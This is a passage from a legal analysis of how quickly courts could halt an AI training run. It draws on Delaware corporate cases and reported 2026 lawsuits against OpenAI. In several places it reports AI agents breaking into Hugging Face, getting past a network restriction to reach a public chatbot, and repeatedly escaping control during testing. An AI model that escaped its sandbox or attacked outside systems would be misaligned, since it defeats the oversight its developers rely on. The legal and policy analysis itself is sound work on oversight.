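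In practice the ban delayed Martin Marietta by more than four months. As *Martin Marietta Materials v Vulcan Materials* notes, the company missed the June meeting and had to wait another year to run candidates for Vulcan's board. Martin Marietta complained about this on appeal, but Jacobs answered that the equities still favored Vulcan because the longer delay resulted from the agreement's terms and Martin Marietta's own conduct.

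A judge could use the same reasoning against a developer that started a run without giving the notice its contract required. If the developer had trained for 40 days in breach of the contract, the judge might forbid training for the next 40. The developer could lose more than those 40 days if, like Arcee AI, it could only afford its machines for a fixed period. Otherwise it would finish later, so a time-limited ban suits a plaintiff who wanted to be consulted or wanted time for safety tests.

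### An order about who runs a game studio

In 2021, the South Korean publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the video game *Subnautica*, for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough by the end of 2025. The contract left operational control, including decisions about when to launch games, with the two founders and the chief executive, Ted Gill, as long as at least one of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for cause.

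By 2025 the studio was planning an early release of *Subnautica 2* on August 14 and projected enough revenue to trigger the extra payment. Krafton locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online store where it would publish the game. On July 1 it sent all three men termination letters. Fortis Advisors, acting for the studio's former stockholders, sued nine days later. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Vice Chancellor Will, 2026) gives the dates.

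| Date | Days after complaint | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | 0 | Fortis sues and asks for expedition |
| July 18 | 8 | Will expedites part of the case |
| August 4 | 25 | Krafton answers the complaint |
| August 14 | 35 | Planned early release of *Subnautica 2* |
| September 12 | 64 | Hearing on disputes over evidence |
| November 6 | 119 | Both sides file pretrial briefs |
| November 17–19 | 130–132 | Trial |
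| December 31 | 174 | Original end of the period for earning the extra payment |
| January 9, 2026 | 183 | Final argument |
| March 16 | 249 | Will decides for Fortis |

Will reinstated Gill as chief executive and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam immediately. She also barred Krafton from using the studio's board, or any other corporate means, to interfere with his decision about the early release. She didn't reinstate the founders, because they had already stepped back from daily work and the contract required only one of the three to be in charge. She extended the period for earning the extra payment by 258 days, the time between Gill's termination and her ruling.

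She didn't have to decide whether the game was ready. Krafton had given its unreadiness as the only reason for the terminations but then dropped that argument, and Will noted that the contract gave Gill the launch decision whatever state the game was in. A plaintiff suing over a training run could try to frame the case similarly. Suppose an agreement requires a safety committee to approve any run above a certain size, and the company starts one without asking. The judge would only need to decide whether the committee had the right to approve the run, and could leave the committee to assess the model's dangers.

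A few days after Will's decision, Gill complained that Krafton had chosen the game's release date without his permission, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO says publisher Krafton ‘self-servingly’ chose its release*. The studio's leaders then asked the court to hold Krafton in contempt, or punish it for disobeying the order, though the only source for this is a short summary by Game Industry Library. By July 1, 2026, the parties had settled. Gill stepped down again and the developers got larger bonuses, according to Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*. Holt's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) also dates the end of the dispute to July 1, 107 days after the ruling.

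A plaintiff who wins an order against a training run might likewise have to go back to court to enforce it.

### Where the extra months went

| | Desktop Metal | Martin Marietta | Fortis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 2 days | 4 days | 3 days |
| Last argument or submission to decision | 5 days | about 3 weeks | 66 days |
| Start to decision | 98 days | 144 days, from the bid | 249 days |
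| Nearest deadline | Contract end date, 7 days after the decision | Stockholder meeting, 28 days after the decision | End of the earning period, 75 days before the decision |

The trials were all short, so the difference in total time comes from what happened before and after them. Desktop Metal got to trial in 85 days and Fortis in 130. McCormick decided Desktop Metal 12 days after trial, while Will took 117 days to decide Fortis, including 51 for written arguments and a final hearing. If Will had also taken 12 days, she would have ruled on December 1, day 144 of the case, which is the same number of days Martin Marietta took.

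Deadlines seem to explain much of this. McCormick ruled a week before the contract's end date, and Strine ruled four weeks before Vulcan's meeting. Fortis also had a deadline, because the period for earning the extra payment ended on December 31. But Will had less reason to hurry because she could extend that period to make up for the winner's lost time, which she did.

She couldn't do the same for someone trying to stop a training run, because an extension can't undo a run that finishes while the judge is writing the opinion. The plaintiff should make this point at the first hearing, and should ask the judge to rule as soon as the trial ends and explain later. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled first and explained later in the Martin Marietta appeal, issuing its full opinion 40 days after its ruling.

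Disputed facts also slowed the Fortis case, even though Will had narrowed it. She expedited only the question of who should control the studio, because losing control of a unique asset threatened irreparable harm, and left the money claims for a second phase. Krafton then changed its defense, and by September it was arguing that the founders had abandoned their jobs and that all three men had copied huge numbers of company files. Will therefore had to determine what Krafton knew about the founders' reduced roles, when it found out about the files, and whether anyone had meant to deceive Krafton. The record included 17 depositions and 1,538 exhibits.

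Krafton's own messages were the strongest evidence of its motives. When a senior executive suggested that a takeover of the studio might be easier than a deal, Krafton's chief executive replied, "Set a date." He had also asked ChatGPT how to take control, and he admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant chat logs. Fortis presumably had little of this when it sued, and a stockholder who accuses directors of bad faith would also need months to get similar evidence.

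Expert evidence probably mattered less. Only two of the eight witnesses who testified live in the Fortis trial were experts, and one of them, Ryan Bubb, mostly explained how contracts like Krafton's work. Krafton had already dropped the most technical question, whether the game was ready. A trial over a model's dangers would have to decide technical questions, so a technology case could take longer than 249 days.

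The winners' cases were also easier because their contracts had clauses that an ordinary stockholder would not have. Martin Marietta and Krafton had each agreed in writing that money wouldn't make up for a breach, and Jacobs held that such a clause is enough by itself to establish irreparable harm. Krafton's contract also gave the sellers a right to specific performance. Will explained that a plaintiff seeking specific performance often has to make a "clear and convincing" case, but if the parties agreed to it in advance, the other side must give a persuasive reason not to enforce that agreement.

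All of these judgments would have come after a 90-day run ended, even if the plaintiff had sued on the run's first day. The Desktop Metal ruling would have come eight days after the end. At that pace, a stockholder would have to sue by about day 20 to get a judgment before day 118, the earliest release date estimated above.

The plaintiff could ask for a temporary order that lasts until the judgment. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier for 100,000 idle chips, such an order would cost the developer $470 million over 98 days and almost $1.2 billion over 249 days. Few judges would impose that cost for long when they have seen little evidence.

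### How fast an appeal can go

The losing side can appeal a final judgment to the Delaware Supreme Court, which decided the Martin Marietta appeal 17 days after the judgment. Strine entered his final judgment on May 14, ten days after his opinion, and the Supreme Court agreed to expedite the appeal two days later. *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Decision to Delay Hostile Offer* (2012) reports that the lawyers finished their briefs within two weeks. The justices heard argument on May 31 and affirmed the injunction the same day. The ruling cleared the way for Vulcan's meeting the next day, according to Westlaw Journal's *Delaware justices won’t free Martin Marietta’s $5.3 billion bid for Vulcan* (2012).

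The justices would probably have taken longer without Vulcan's meeting. They took about nine months to affirm the AMC settlement, after the share conversion had gone ahead. The end of a training run could serve as a similar deadline if the developer were still allowed to train. If an order had already stopped the run, the developer would have to persuade the justices that its idle chips justified a quick ruling.

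Appealing an order that comes before the final judgment is harder. In federal court, a party can usually appeal a preliminary injunction right away. In Delaware, it needs permission under the Delaware Supreme Court's Rule 42. The party asks the trial judge, normally within ten days, to certify that the order decides an important issue that shouldn't wait until the end of the case. The Supreme Court then decides for itself whether to hear the appeal, and it treats these appeals as exceptional. A developer under a preliminary injunction may therefore have no appeal until after the trial, and a TRO will often have ended before the court could rule on an appeal.

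A plaintiff who loses a preliminary injunction motion has the same problem, and it is more serious because the run continues. The plaintiff has ten days to ask for permission to appeal, and two courts then need time to rule on the request. Most of the remaining training could be finished by then.

McCormick avoided this difficulty in the Desktop Metal case by using Chancery's Rule 54(b), which lets a judge enter a final judgment on some claims while the others continue. She wrote that there was "every reason to allow immediate appeal". In the Krafton case, Will also asked the lawyers for a partial judgment within three business days. Krafton said in a statement published by Wccftech that it disagreed with her ruling and was "evaluating our options", but it eventually settled. If a judge decides after trial that a training run must stop, and leaves damages for later, a partial final judgment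 would let the developer appeal at once.

### Training during the appeal

Nano had 48 hours to sign the security agreement, and filing an appeal wouldn't have extended that deadline. To get more time, it would have needed a *stay*, an order that suspends a judgment while a higher court reviews it.

A party that wants a stay normally asks the trial judge first and then the Delaware Supreme Court. The courts consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether that party would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and the public interest. The developer would point to its idle machines and to competitors who are still training. The plaintiff would answer that those losses are financial, that it has posted a bond against them if the order came before trial, and that a stay would let the developer finish the model the court has forbidden.

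If a court stopped a 90-day training run on day 60 and the developer got a stay five days later, training would resume on day 65 and finish on day 95. If the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 17 days after the original order, as it did in Martin Marietta, the ruling would come on day 77, with 18 days of training left. If the appeal took six weeks, training would finish before the court ruled.

The plaintiff's best response is probably to propose a very fast appeal instead of a stay. Keeping the run paused for 17 days would cost the developer about $82 million at the assumed price, much less than waiting for a normal appeal, and the developer would keep its checkpoint. The justices might also be more willing to leave the injunction in place if they expected to rule within weeks.

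If the plaintiff lost at trial, a stay wouldn't help, because there would be no order to suspend. The plaintiff would have to ask for a new injunction lasting through the appeal, as Rose Izzo in effect did when she tried to delay AMC's share conversion. Vice Chancellor Zurn refused because more delay might have bankrupted AMC. A large AI developer would have trouble arguing that a few weeks' pause would bankrupt it, but a start-up that had spent most of its money on one run might be able to.

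The court could also suspend only part of an injunction. It might let the developer continue training but forbid it to release the model, or to use it except for safety tests, until the appeal is over. A judge who is unsure about the case may find this attractive, since the chips would not sit idle and the public would have no access to the model. But the developer would have the finished weights by the time the justices ruled, and a plaintiff who had won at trial would then need a new order requiring the developer to delete them.

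## Suits to halt AI development in Florida and California

None of the companies in the Chancery cases so far was training an AI model. The plaintiffs who have asked judges to halt AI development went to other courts, mainly in Florida and California, and the press had not reported any order in their favor by late November 2026. Florida asked a state judge on September 28 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval, and was still waiting for an answer 45 days later. OpenAI had already paused some of its training when Florida asked, but resumed it three days later.

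### Florida's motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The case was initially about ChatGPT's users. Prosecutors had read the chat logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025, and Uthmeier accused OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public.

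On September 28, Florida's attorney general moved for a temporary injunction, which is roughly equivalent to a preliminary injunction in Chancery. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six things he wants OpenAI to stop doing. Five concern ChatGPT and its users, such as offering it to minors in Florida. The other is developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval".

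| Date in 2026 | Days after the complaint | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 0 | Florida sues |
| By September 14 | at most 105 | A federal judge returns the case to state court |
| September 20 | 111 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| September 25 | 116 | OpenAI announces that the pause continues |
| September 28 | 119 | Florida moves for a temporary injunction |
| October 1 | 122 | OpenAI resumes training |
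| October 23 | 144 | OpenAI discloses that it has resumed |
| November 12 | 164 | The motion is still pending |

The last entry comes from court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The Florida judge isn't yet unusually late after 45 days. Anthem got its temporary restraining order (TRO) in one day, but Florida asked for the slower kind of order, and AMC's preliminary injunction hearing was planned for day 66.

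Florida also waited 119 days after suing to ask for a halt to training. It had less reason to ask in June, because some of the events it now relies on happened later. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Florida filed its motion 69 days after that announcement, about three quarters of the length of a 90-day training run, even though Uthmeier had a staff of lawyers and a lawsuit already on file.

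Florida's attorney general mainly argued that OpenAI agreed with him, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Altman had told the UN Security Council the week before that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the whole industry. An injunction in this case would bind OpenAI but not its competitors.

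One statement Uthmeier quotes could be more useful to a stockholder than to Florida. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control, and that OpenAI wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Stockholders rarely have early evidence of what directors knew, but in this case a director said it in public. The company would answer that a board can weigh such a warning and lawfully decide to continue.

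### A detour through federal court

Part of Florida's delay came from *removal*, in which a defendant moves a case from state court to the federal court for the same area. The defendant doesn't need permission. Once it files a notice, the state judge can't act on the case unless a federal judge sends it back.

OpenAI removed the Florida case to federal court in the Southern District of Florida. Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back, writing that the defendants "clearly fail[ed] to satisfy the requirements" for federal jurisdiction. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported her ruling on September 14, and Uthmeier filed his motion two weeks later. A defendant can therefore gain time by removing a case even when the federal court lacks jurisdiction.

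A developer sued by a stockholder in Delaware might also try to move the case to federal court. Federal courts take cases from state courts on two main grounds. One is that the claim arises under federal law, which a claim about directors' duties under Delaware law does not. The other is *diversity*, which requires that no plaintiff be a citizen of the same state as any defendant and that more than $75,000 be at stake. A corporation is a citizen of the states where it is incorporated and headquartered, so OpenAI is a citizen of Delaware and California and couldn't use diversity against a stockholder from either state.

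If a New York stockholder sued OpenAI in Delaware, OpenAI would face the *forum-defendant rule*. This federal statute bars defendants from removing a case to federal court on diversity grounds if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Congress created diversity jurisdiction to protect outsiders from local bias, and a Delaware company isn't an outsider in a Delaware court.

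However, the word "served" lets a company remove the case before the plaintiff has formally delivered the complaint, which the company may learn of by watching the court's docket. Lawyers call this *snap removal*. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware allowed it in 2018, in *Encompass Insurance v. Stone Mansion Restaurant*. The stockholder can guard against it by serving the company at once. Every Delaware corporation must keep an agent in the state to accept legal papers, so service could take less than a day if the papers are ready.

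Large class actions have their own removal statute, and the forum-defendant rule doesn't apply to them. But the statute exempts class actions that solely concern a corporation's internal affairs under the law of the state where it is incorporated. That exemption should cover most stockholder suits over a training run.

If the developer removed the case anyway, the stockholder could ask the federal judge for a TRO, and any TRO that Chancery had already issued would stay in force until it expired or the federal judge changed it. The bigger problem for the stockholder would be a delayed preliminary injunction hearing. If the stockholder files with 60 days of training left and Chancery would have held the hearing on day 52, losing 20 days to removal would push it to day 72, after the run has finished.

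### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI responded to Florida's motion by pointing out that it had already paused training of its most capable models. On September 25, three days before the motion, it had said that training, evaluation and tool use of those models "remain paused" after an agent in training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

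The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on October 23 that it had ended that pause on October 1. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to the company statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A voluntary pause makes urgent relief harder to get because the plaintiff has to show that harm is imminent. A developer that has stopped training and set no date to resume can point to a promise like the one that worked in *Mody* and to the lack of a date, which worked in *Byrne*.

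But OpenAI's public statement was much weaker than the sworn one in *Mody*. It didn't set a minimum length for the pause or promise any warning before the restart. A judge who refused an order on September 30 because training had stopped would have relied on a pause that ended the next day. Unless OpenAI told Florida privately, Florida didn't learn of the restart for another 22 days.

A ruling would have come on September 29 at Anthem's pace, two days before OpenAI resumed, and on October 9 at the pace of *Mody*, eight days after it resumed.

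A plaintiff facing a voluntary pause should therefore ask the judge to make it binding, or at least to require ten days' notice before training resumes. A company that has paused loses little under such an order, so the bond should be small. If the company refuses even to give notice, the judge has some reason to think it plans to restart soon. Uthmeier publicly took a similar approach, saying Altman could join the motion if he meant what he said about slowing down.

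OpenAI did accept an enforceable promise in a different dispute. Apple sued it in July over trade secrets for AI hardware and asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction. At a hearing in October, Judge Edward Davila indicated that he would very likely grant one. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence, according to *OpenAI pranon të mos përdorë sekretet tregtare të pretenduara të Apple*, an Albanian account of Bloomberg's reporting. The judge can punish a breach. OpenAI says it doesn't need Apple's secrets, so the promise should restrict its work very little. A promise not to train would restrict it far more, and the Florida judge had not signaled that OpenAI was about to lose.

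Florida also wanted someone outside OpenAI to approve new models, and the October restart shows why that matters. OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of their test environments and fixed the flaws the agents found before resuming. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that they had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

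OpenAI's restart may help the next plaintiff, because the company has now paused training twice in less than three months and resumed both times. A judge who knows this should give less weight to a third pause, unless OpenAI says when it will end or promises notice before resuming.

### The suits of October and November

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. Most of their requests concern ChatGPT's effects on users. But the states also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026).

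Filing in eight states gives the plaintiffs eight chances to find a judge who moves quickly. OpenAI can try to remove each case to federal court, but it can't use diversity jurisdiction to do so, because a state isn't a citizen of any state.

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco's state court under a California statute against unfair business practices. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They made the broadest request, asking the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

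*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint calls for an "immediate injunction". A plaintiff who wants an order before trial normally has to file a separate motion with evidence, and it is unclear whether the nonprofits have done so. Until they do, the judge has no request for a pretrial order to rule on. The nonprofits may also have to show that they lost money or property, which California requires of private plaintiffs under this statute.

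Their proposed order would be hard to apply to a training run, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained and tested. A company could start a large run, say that it expects a cheaper model of about the same ability, and discover at the end that it was wrong. The order would work better against a model's release, because test results exist by then. A limit on the computation used in training would be easier to check, though it would also block some large runs that would produce nothing new.

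Read literally, the nonprofits' order would also stop a company from improving its best existing model with more reinforcement learning.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court four days later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on how OpenAI trains and tests models before release. Bonta alleges the company removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

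Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. As with the nonprofits, it isn't clear whether he has asked the judge to order anything before trial. No ruling in either case had been reported by late November, when both were about two weeks old, so the cases don't yet show much about how fast San Francisco's judges would move.

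Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. Even with subpoenas to help him investigate, which a stockholder wouldn't have, he needed more time than a 90-day training run lasts.

His approach does suggest a cheaper order for a stockholder to request. A judge could let training continue on the condition that the developer keeps the model off the internet and monitors its agents. The chips would keep running, so the bond should be much smaller than for a complete halt. This order would suit a plaintiff who worries about accidents during training, but not one who thinks the finished model is the danger.

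### Musk's 95 days

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is the only one of these disputes that has gone from an injunction motion to a verdict. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2024 over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. On November 29 he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on March 4, 2025, 95 days later.

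Musk's wait for a ruling wasn't drastically longer than Anthem's 85-day wait for the same kind of ruling in Chancery. But Anthem had a temporary restraining order in force while it waited, and Musk had no order. A developer in OpenAI's position could have started and finished a 90-day training run between Musk's motion and the ruling.

When Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction, she offered an expedited trial on the central claim in the fall of 2025, roughly a year after Musk had requested the injunction. The trial opened on April 28, 2026, 515 days after his request. On May 18, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict and closed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

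Delay, the reason for that verdict, could also count against a stockholder who objects to a developer's whole strategy. The stockholder may have known about the strategy for years, and the developer will argue that they should have sued when it announced the strategy. That defense is much weaker against a claim about one new run, based on facts that came out last week. In *Mody*, a delay of only two months also counted against the plaintiff.

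Musk's companies have another case against OpenAI, about competition between chatbots. Infobae reports that they filed it in Texas in August 2025 and that the judge recently moved the trial by 60 days, to March 15, 2027, which is 567 days after the complaint. The 60-day change alone is two thirds the length of a 90-day training run, but neither side in that case is trying to get a ruling before a run ends.

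### What would carry over to Delaware

How long plaintiffs take to ask for an order would matter in any court. Florida took 69 days and California 118, both counted from a public announcement, and both states had lawyers on staff. A stockholder with a narrower claim and a complaint drafted in advance could be much quicker, as Anthem was. But if someone starts investigating only after reading the news, most of a training run could be over before a judge sees the case.

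It is harder to infer from the speed of these judges how quickly Chancery would act. Chancery is a specialist court that expects to rearrange its calendar for urgent corporate cases. The Florida case is in a county court system that also handles crimes and family disputes, and Musk's was in a federal court with a similarly mixed workload. Musk also wanted a jury, which Chancery doesn't use.

Uthmeier argues that to get an injunction under Florida's consumer protection law, he has to show only a "clear legal right" to one, which he can do by showing that he is likely to win the case. If he is right, he may not have to prove irreparable harm, which a stockholder in Chancery must prove. Florida's rules also let a judge waive the bond when the state asks for an injunction, which would spare him one of the stockholder's worst problems.

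The Florida law makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that one could control model development elsewhere. Delaware's Court of Chancery would have less trouble, because its injunctions bind the company itself, wherever its computers are. Vice Chancellor Will, for example, ordered a South Korean publisher to restore access to a game studio's account.

No comparable suit in Chancery has come to light, perhaps partly because of the ownership rules for public benefit corporations. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders who claim that the directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that stake would be worth billions, and few people who own that much of a company want to stop work on its main product.

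The threshold falls sharply once a company is listed on a national stock exchange. The plaintiffs then need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic has filed for a public offering and OpenAI is preparing for one, so a pension fund or a group of smaller investors could soon qualify. But a stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so buying stock after hearing about a run would usually be too late to challenge the board's approval of it.

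## GPT-6 Astra: how much warning a plaintiff would have had

A pension fund that wanted to stop GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, and already owned enough OpenAI stock to sue, would have had 27 days between the company's first public warning that the model might be dangerous and the start of its release. Astra was the product of OpenAI's largest training run so far, and the company had probably done most of the training by the time it gave that warning.

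### The public calendar

OpenAI had mentioned the model a little earlier, on August 1, when it credited some mathematical results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The quotation appears in *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about the model. From this, outsiders could conclude that Astra existed and worked, but not that it was dangerous.

The first warning came on Friday, August 7. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI said it was pausing internal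 work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and gave no release date.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

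On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and that the company had restarted the large RL run four days earlier. The release began on September 3 with a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|---|
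| August 1 | 6 days before | OpenAI calls Astra its next major model |
| August 7 | 0 | OpenAI can't rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August 18 | 11 | OpenAI discloses the RL pause and the hold on its largest planned RL run |
| August 28 | 21 | OpenAI restarts the large RL run |
| September 1 | 25 | OpenAI names Astra Critical and discloses the restart |
| September 3 | 27 | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |

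The fund would have had 27 days between the first warning and the release, and 10 days between the disclosure of the hold and the restart. The larger RL runs that OpenAI had put on hold were for "future versions of Astra", so an order extending the hold would not have affected the version it released on September 3.

The fund also couldn't have asked a judge to extend the two-week pause, because OpenAI described it only after it was over. The 27 days include time OpenAI added by choosing to delay parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. If those delays moved the release by two weeks, the fund would have had 13 days without them.

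### A suit filed on August 7

Suppose the fund had a complaint ready and filed it, along with any motion it needed, on the day of the first warning. The earlier Chancery cases suggest these dates:

| What the court would do | Pace | Date in 2026 | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on a temporary restraining order (TRO) | Anthem, 1 day | August 8 | 26 days before |
| Enter an agreed status quo order | AMC, 7 days | August 14 | 20 days before |
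| Rule on a TRO from the written filings | *Mody*, 11 days | August 18 | 16 days before |
| Hold a preliminary injunction hearing | First plan in *Mody*, about 52 days | September 28 | 25 days after |
| Open a trial | Twitter, 97 days | November 12 | 70 days after |
| Decide the case after trial | Desktop Metal, 98 days | November 13 | 71 days after |

August 8 was a Saturday, so even a judge in a hurry might have waited until Monday.

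The first three orders would have come before the release if the judge had granted them, but she might well have refused, given what the public knew in August. OpenAI had set no release date, which is why the pension funds in *Byrne* failed to get a TRO, and it had said it was pausing work that didn't meet its new rules. At the pace of *Mody*, the ruling would have come on August 18, the day OpenAI announced that its largest RL run was on hold. That announcement would have made it harder for the fund's lawyers to argue that the harm was imminent.

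A court seems more likely to order notice, as Chancellor McCormick did in *Byrne*. If the order had required five business days' notice, OpenAI would have had to tell the fund about the release by August 27. OpenAI told the public on September 1 that it would make Astra available "soon" and released it two days later. Ten days' notice of any restart would have helped the fund even more. To restart on August 28, OpenAI would have had to give notice by August 18, when it was still describing the run as on hold.

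It is also optimistic to assume the fund would have filed on the day of the warning. If it had needed ten days to prepare, it would have filed on August 17, and a court moving at the pace of *Mody* would have ruled on August 28, the day OpenAI restarted the run. Someone who first learned of the run from the August 18 post and also needed ten days would have filed on the day of the restart.

The fund could have argued that OpenAI could bear a short halt, since it had just voluntarily stopped some of its training for two weeks. The company would have answered that the pause had already hurt it badly. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios reports that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips, so the earlier estimate of $48 million for a ten-day halt gives a rough idea of the cost. But OpenAI continued smaller-scale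 training while it held back the large run, so its loss from a longer hold would have been smaller.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI hasn't published when Astra's pretraining began or ended, so it is hard to say how much of the training a suit could have stopped. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, describes the training in general terms but gives no dates for it.

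OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, says the company collected web pages for the model until about May 2026 and some other data as late as August 6. Astra isn't a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so OpenAI must have pretrained it separately. That pretraining could have started well before May, because developers can add fresh data in later stages. The August 6 date suggests that some training happened after the company had a working model, perhaps even after the first warning.

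The August 1 statement is probably the better clue, because if an internal version of Astra was already producing new mathematics, pretraining was presumably over. A 90-day pretraining run that ended by August 1 would have begun by May 3, 96 days before the first warning. To stop it halfway, the fund would have needed an order by mid-June.

It's also unclear when the two-week pause took place, when OpenAI finished training the released version, and how long the restarted RL run was meant to last. OpenAI was inconsistent about whether that run had begun before the hold. On August 18 it called the run "planned", but on September 1 it said it had "restarted" the run. A plaintiff who must describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail would want to know which was right, because an order against resuming a run might not cover one that had never started.

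### Demanding the company's records

Instead of waiting for a blog post, stockholders can use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They don't need to own 2% of the company. They send a written demand under oath, and the company has five business days to respond. If it refuses or doesn't respond, they can sue in Chancery for the records. The court treats these suits as summary cases, but they often take months.

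If the fund had sent its demand on August 7, OpenAI would have had until August 14 to respond. If OpenAI had refused, the fund could have sued on Monday, August 17. Even if the court had finished the case in 60 days, the fund would have won its documents on October 16, six weeks after the release, and would still have had to write the real complaint.

Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. The amended section mostly limits them to formal records, such as the charter, board minutes and materials given to directors for their decisions. A stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get other documents, such as engineers' messages, the stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the documents are necessary.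 A company that never kept proper minutes may have to hand over whatever records serve the same function.

Board minutes would be useful for a claim that the directors breached their duties, because they could show whether anyone told the directors about a model's dangers before the board approved the run. Pfizer lacked this sort of evidence against Metsera's directors. The minutes would be less useful if the executives started the run without asking the board, though the fund could at least argue that the directors hadn't informed themselves.

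The demand works best if the stockholder sends it before an emergency. But a stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some evidence that it may have happened, and a general worry about AI wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face gave the fund a better reason. A demand sent the next day would have required a response by July 29, nine days before the first warning about Astra. If OpenAI had cooperated, the fund might have learned then what the board knew about the next model.

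### State investigations

A state attorney general can demand documents without owning any stock. Several did after the Hugging Face attack, but slowly compared with Astra's schedule. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to OpenAI on August 4. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on August 24. California served one on September 30 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Baker reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served one (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

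Alabama acted 17 days after the first warning about Astra, California after 54 days and Delaware after at most 87. Only Alabama acted before the release, which left OpenAI just ten days to answer before then. The investigations also began with the July attack, which OpenAI says didn't involve Astra, so prompt answers might have contained little about the model.

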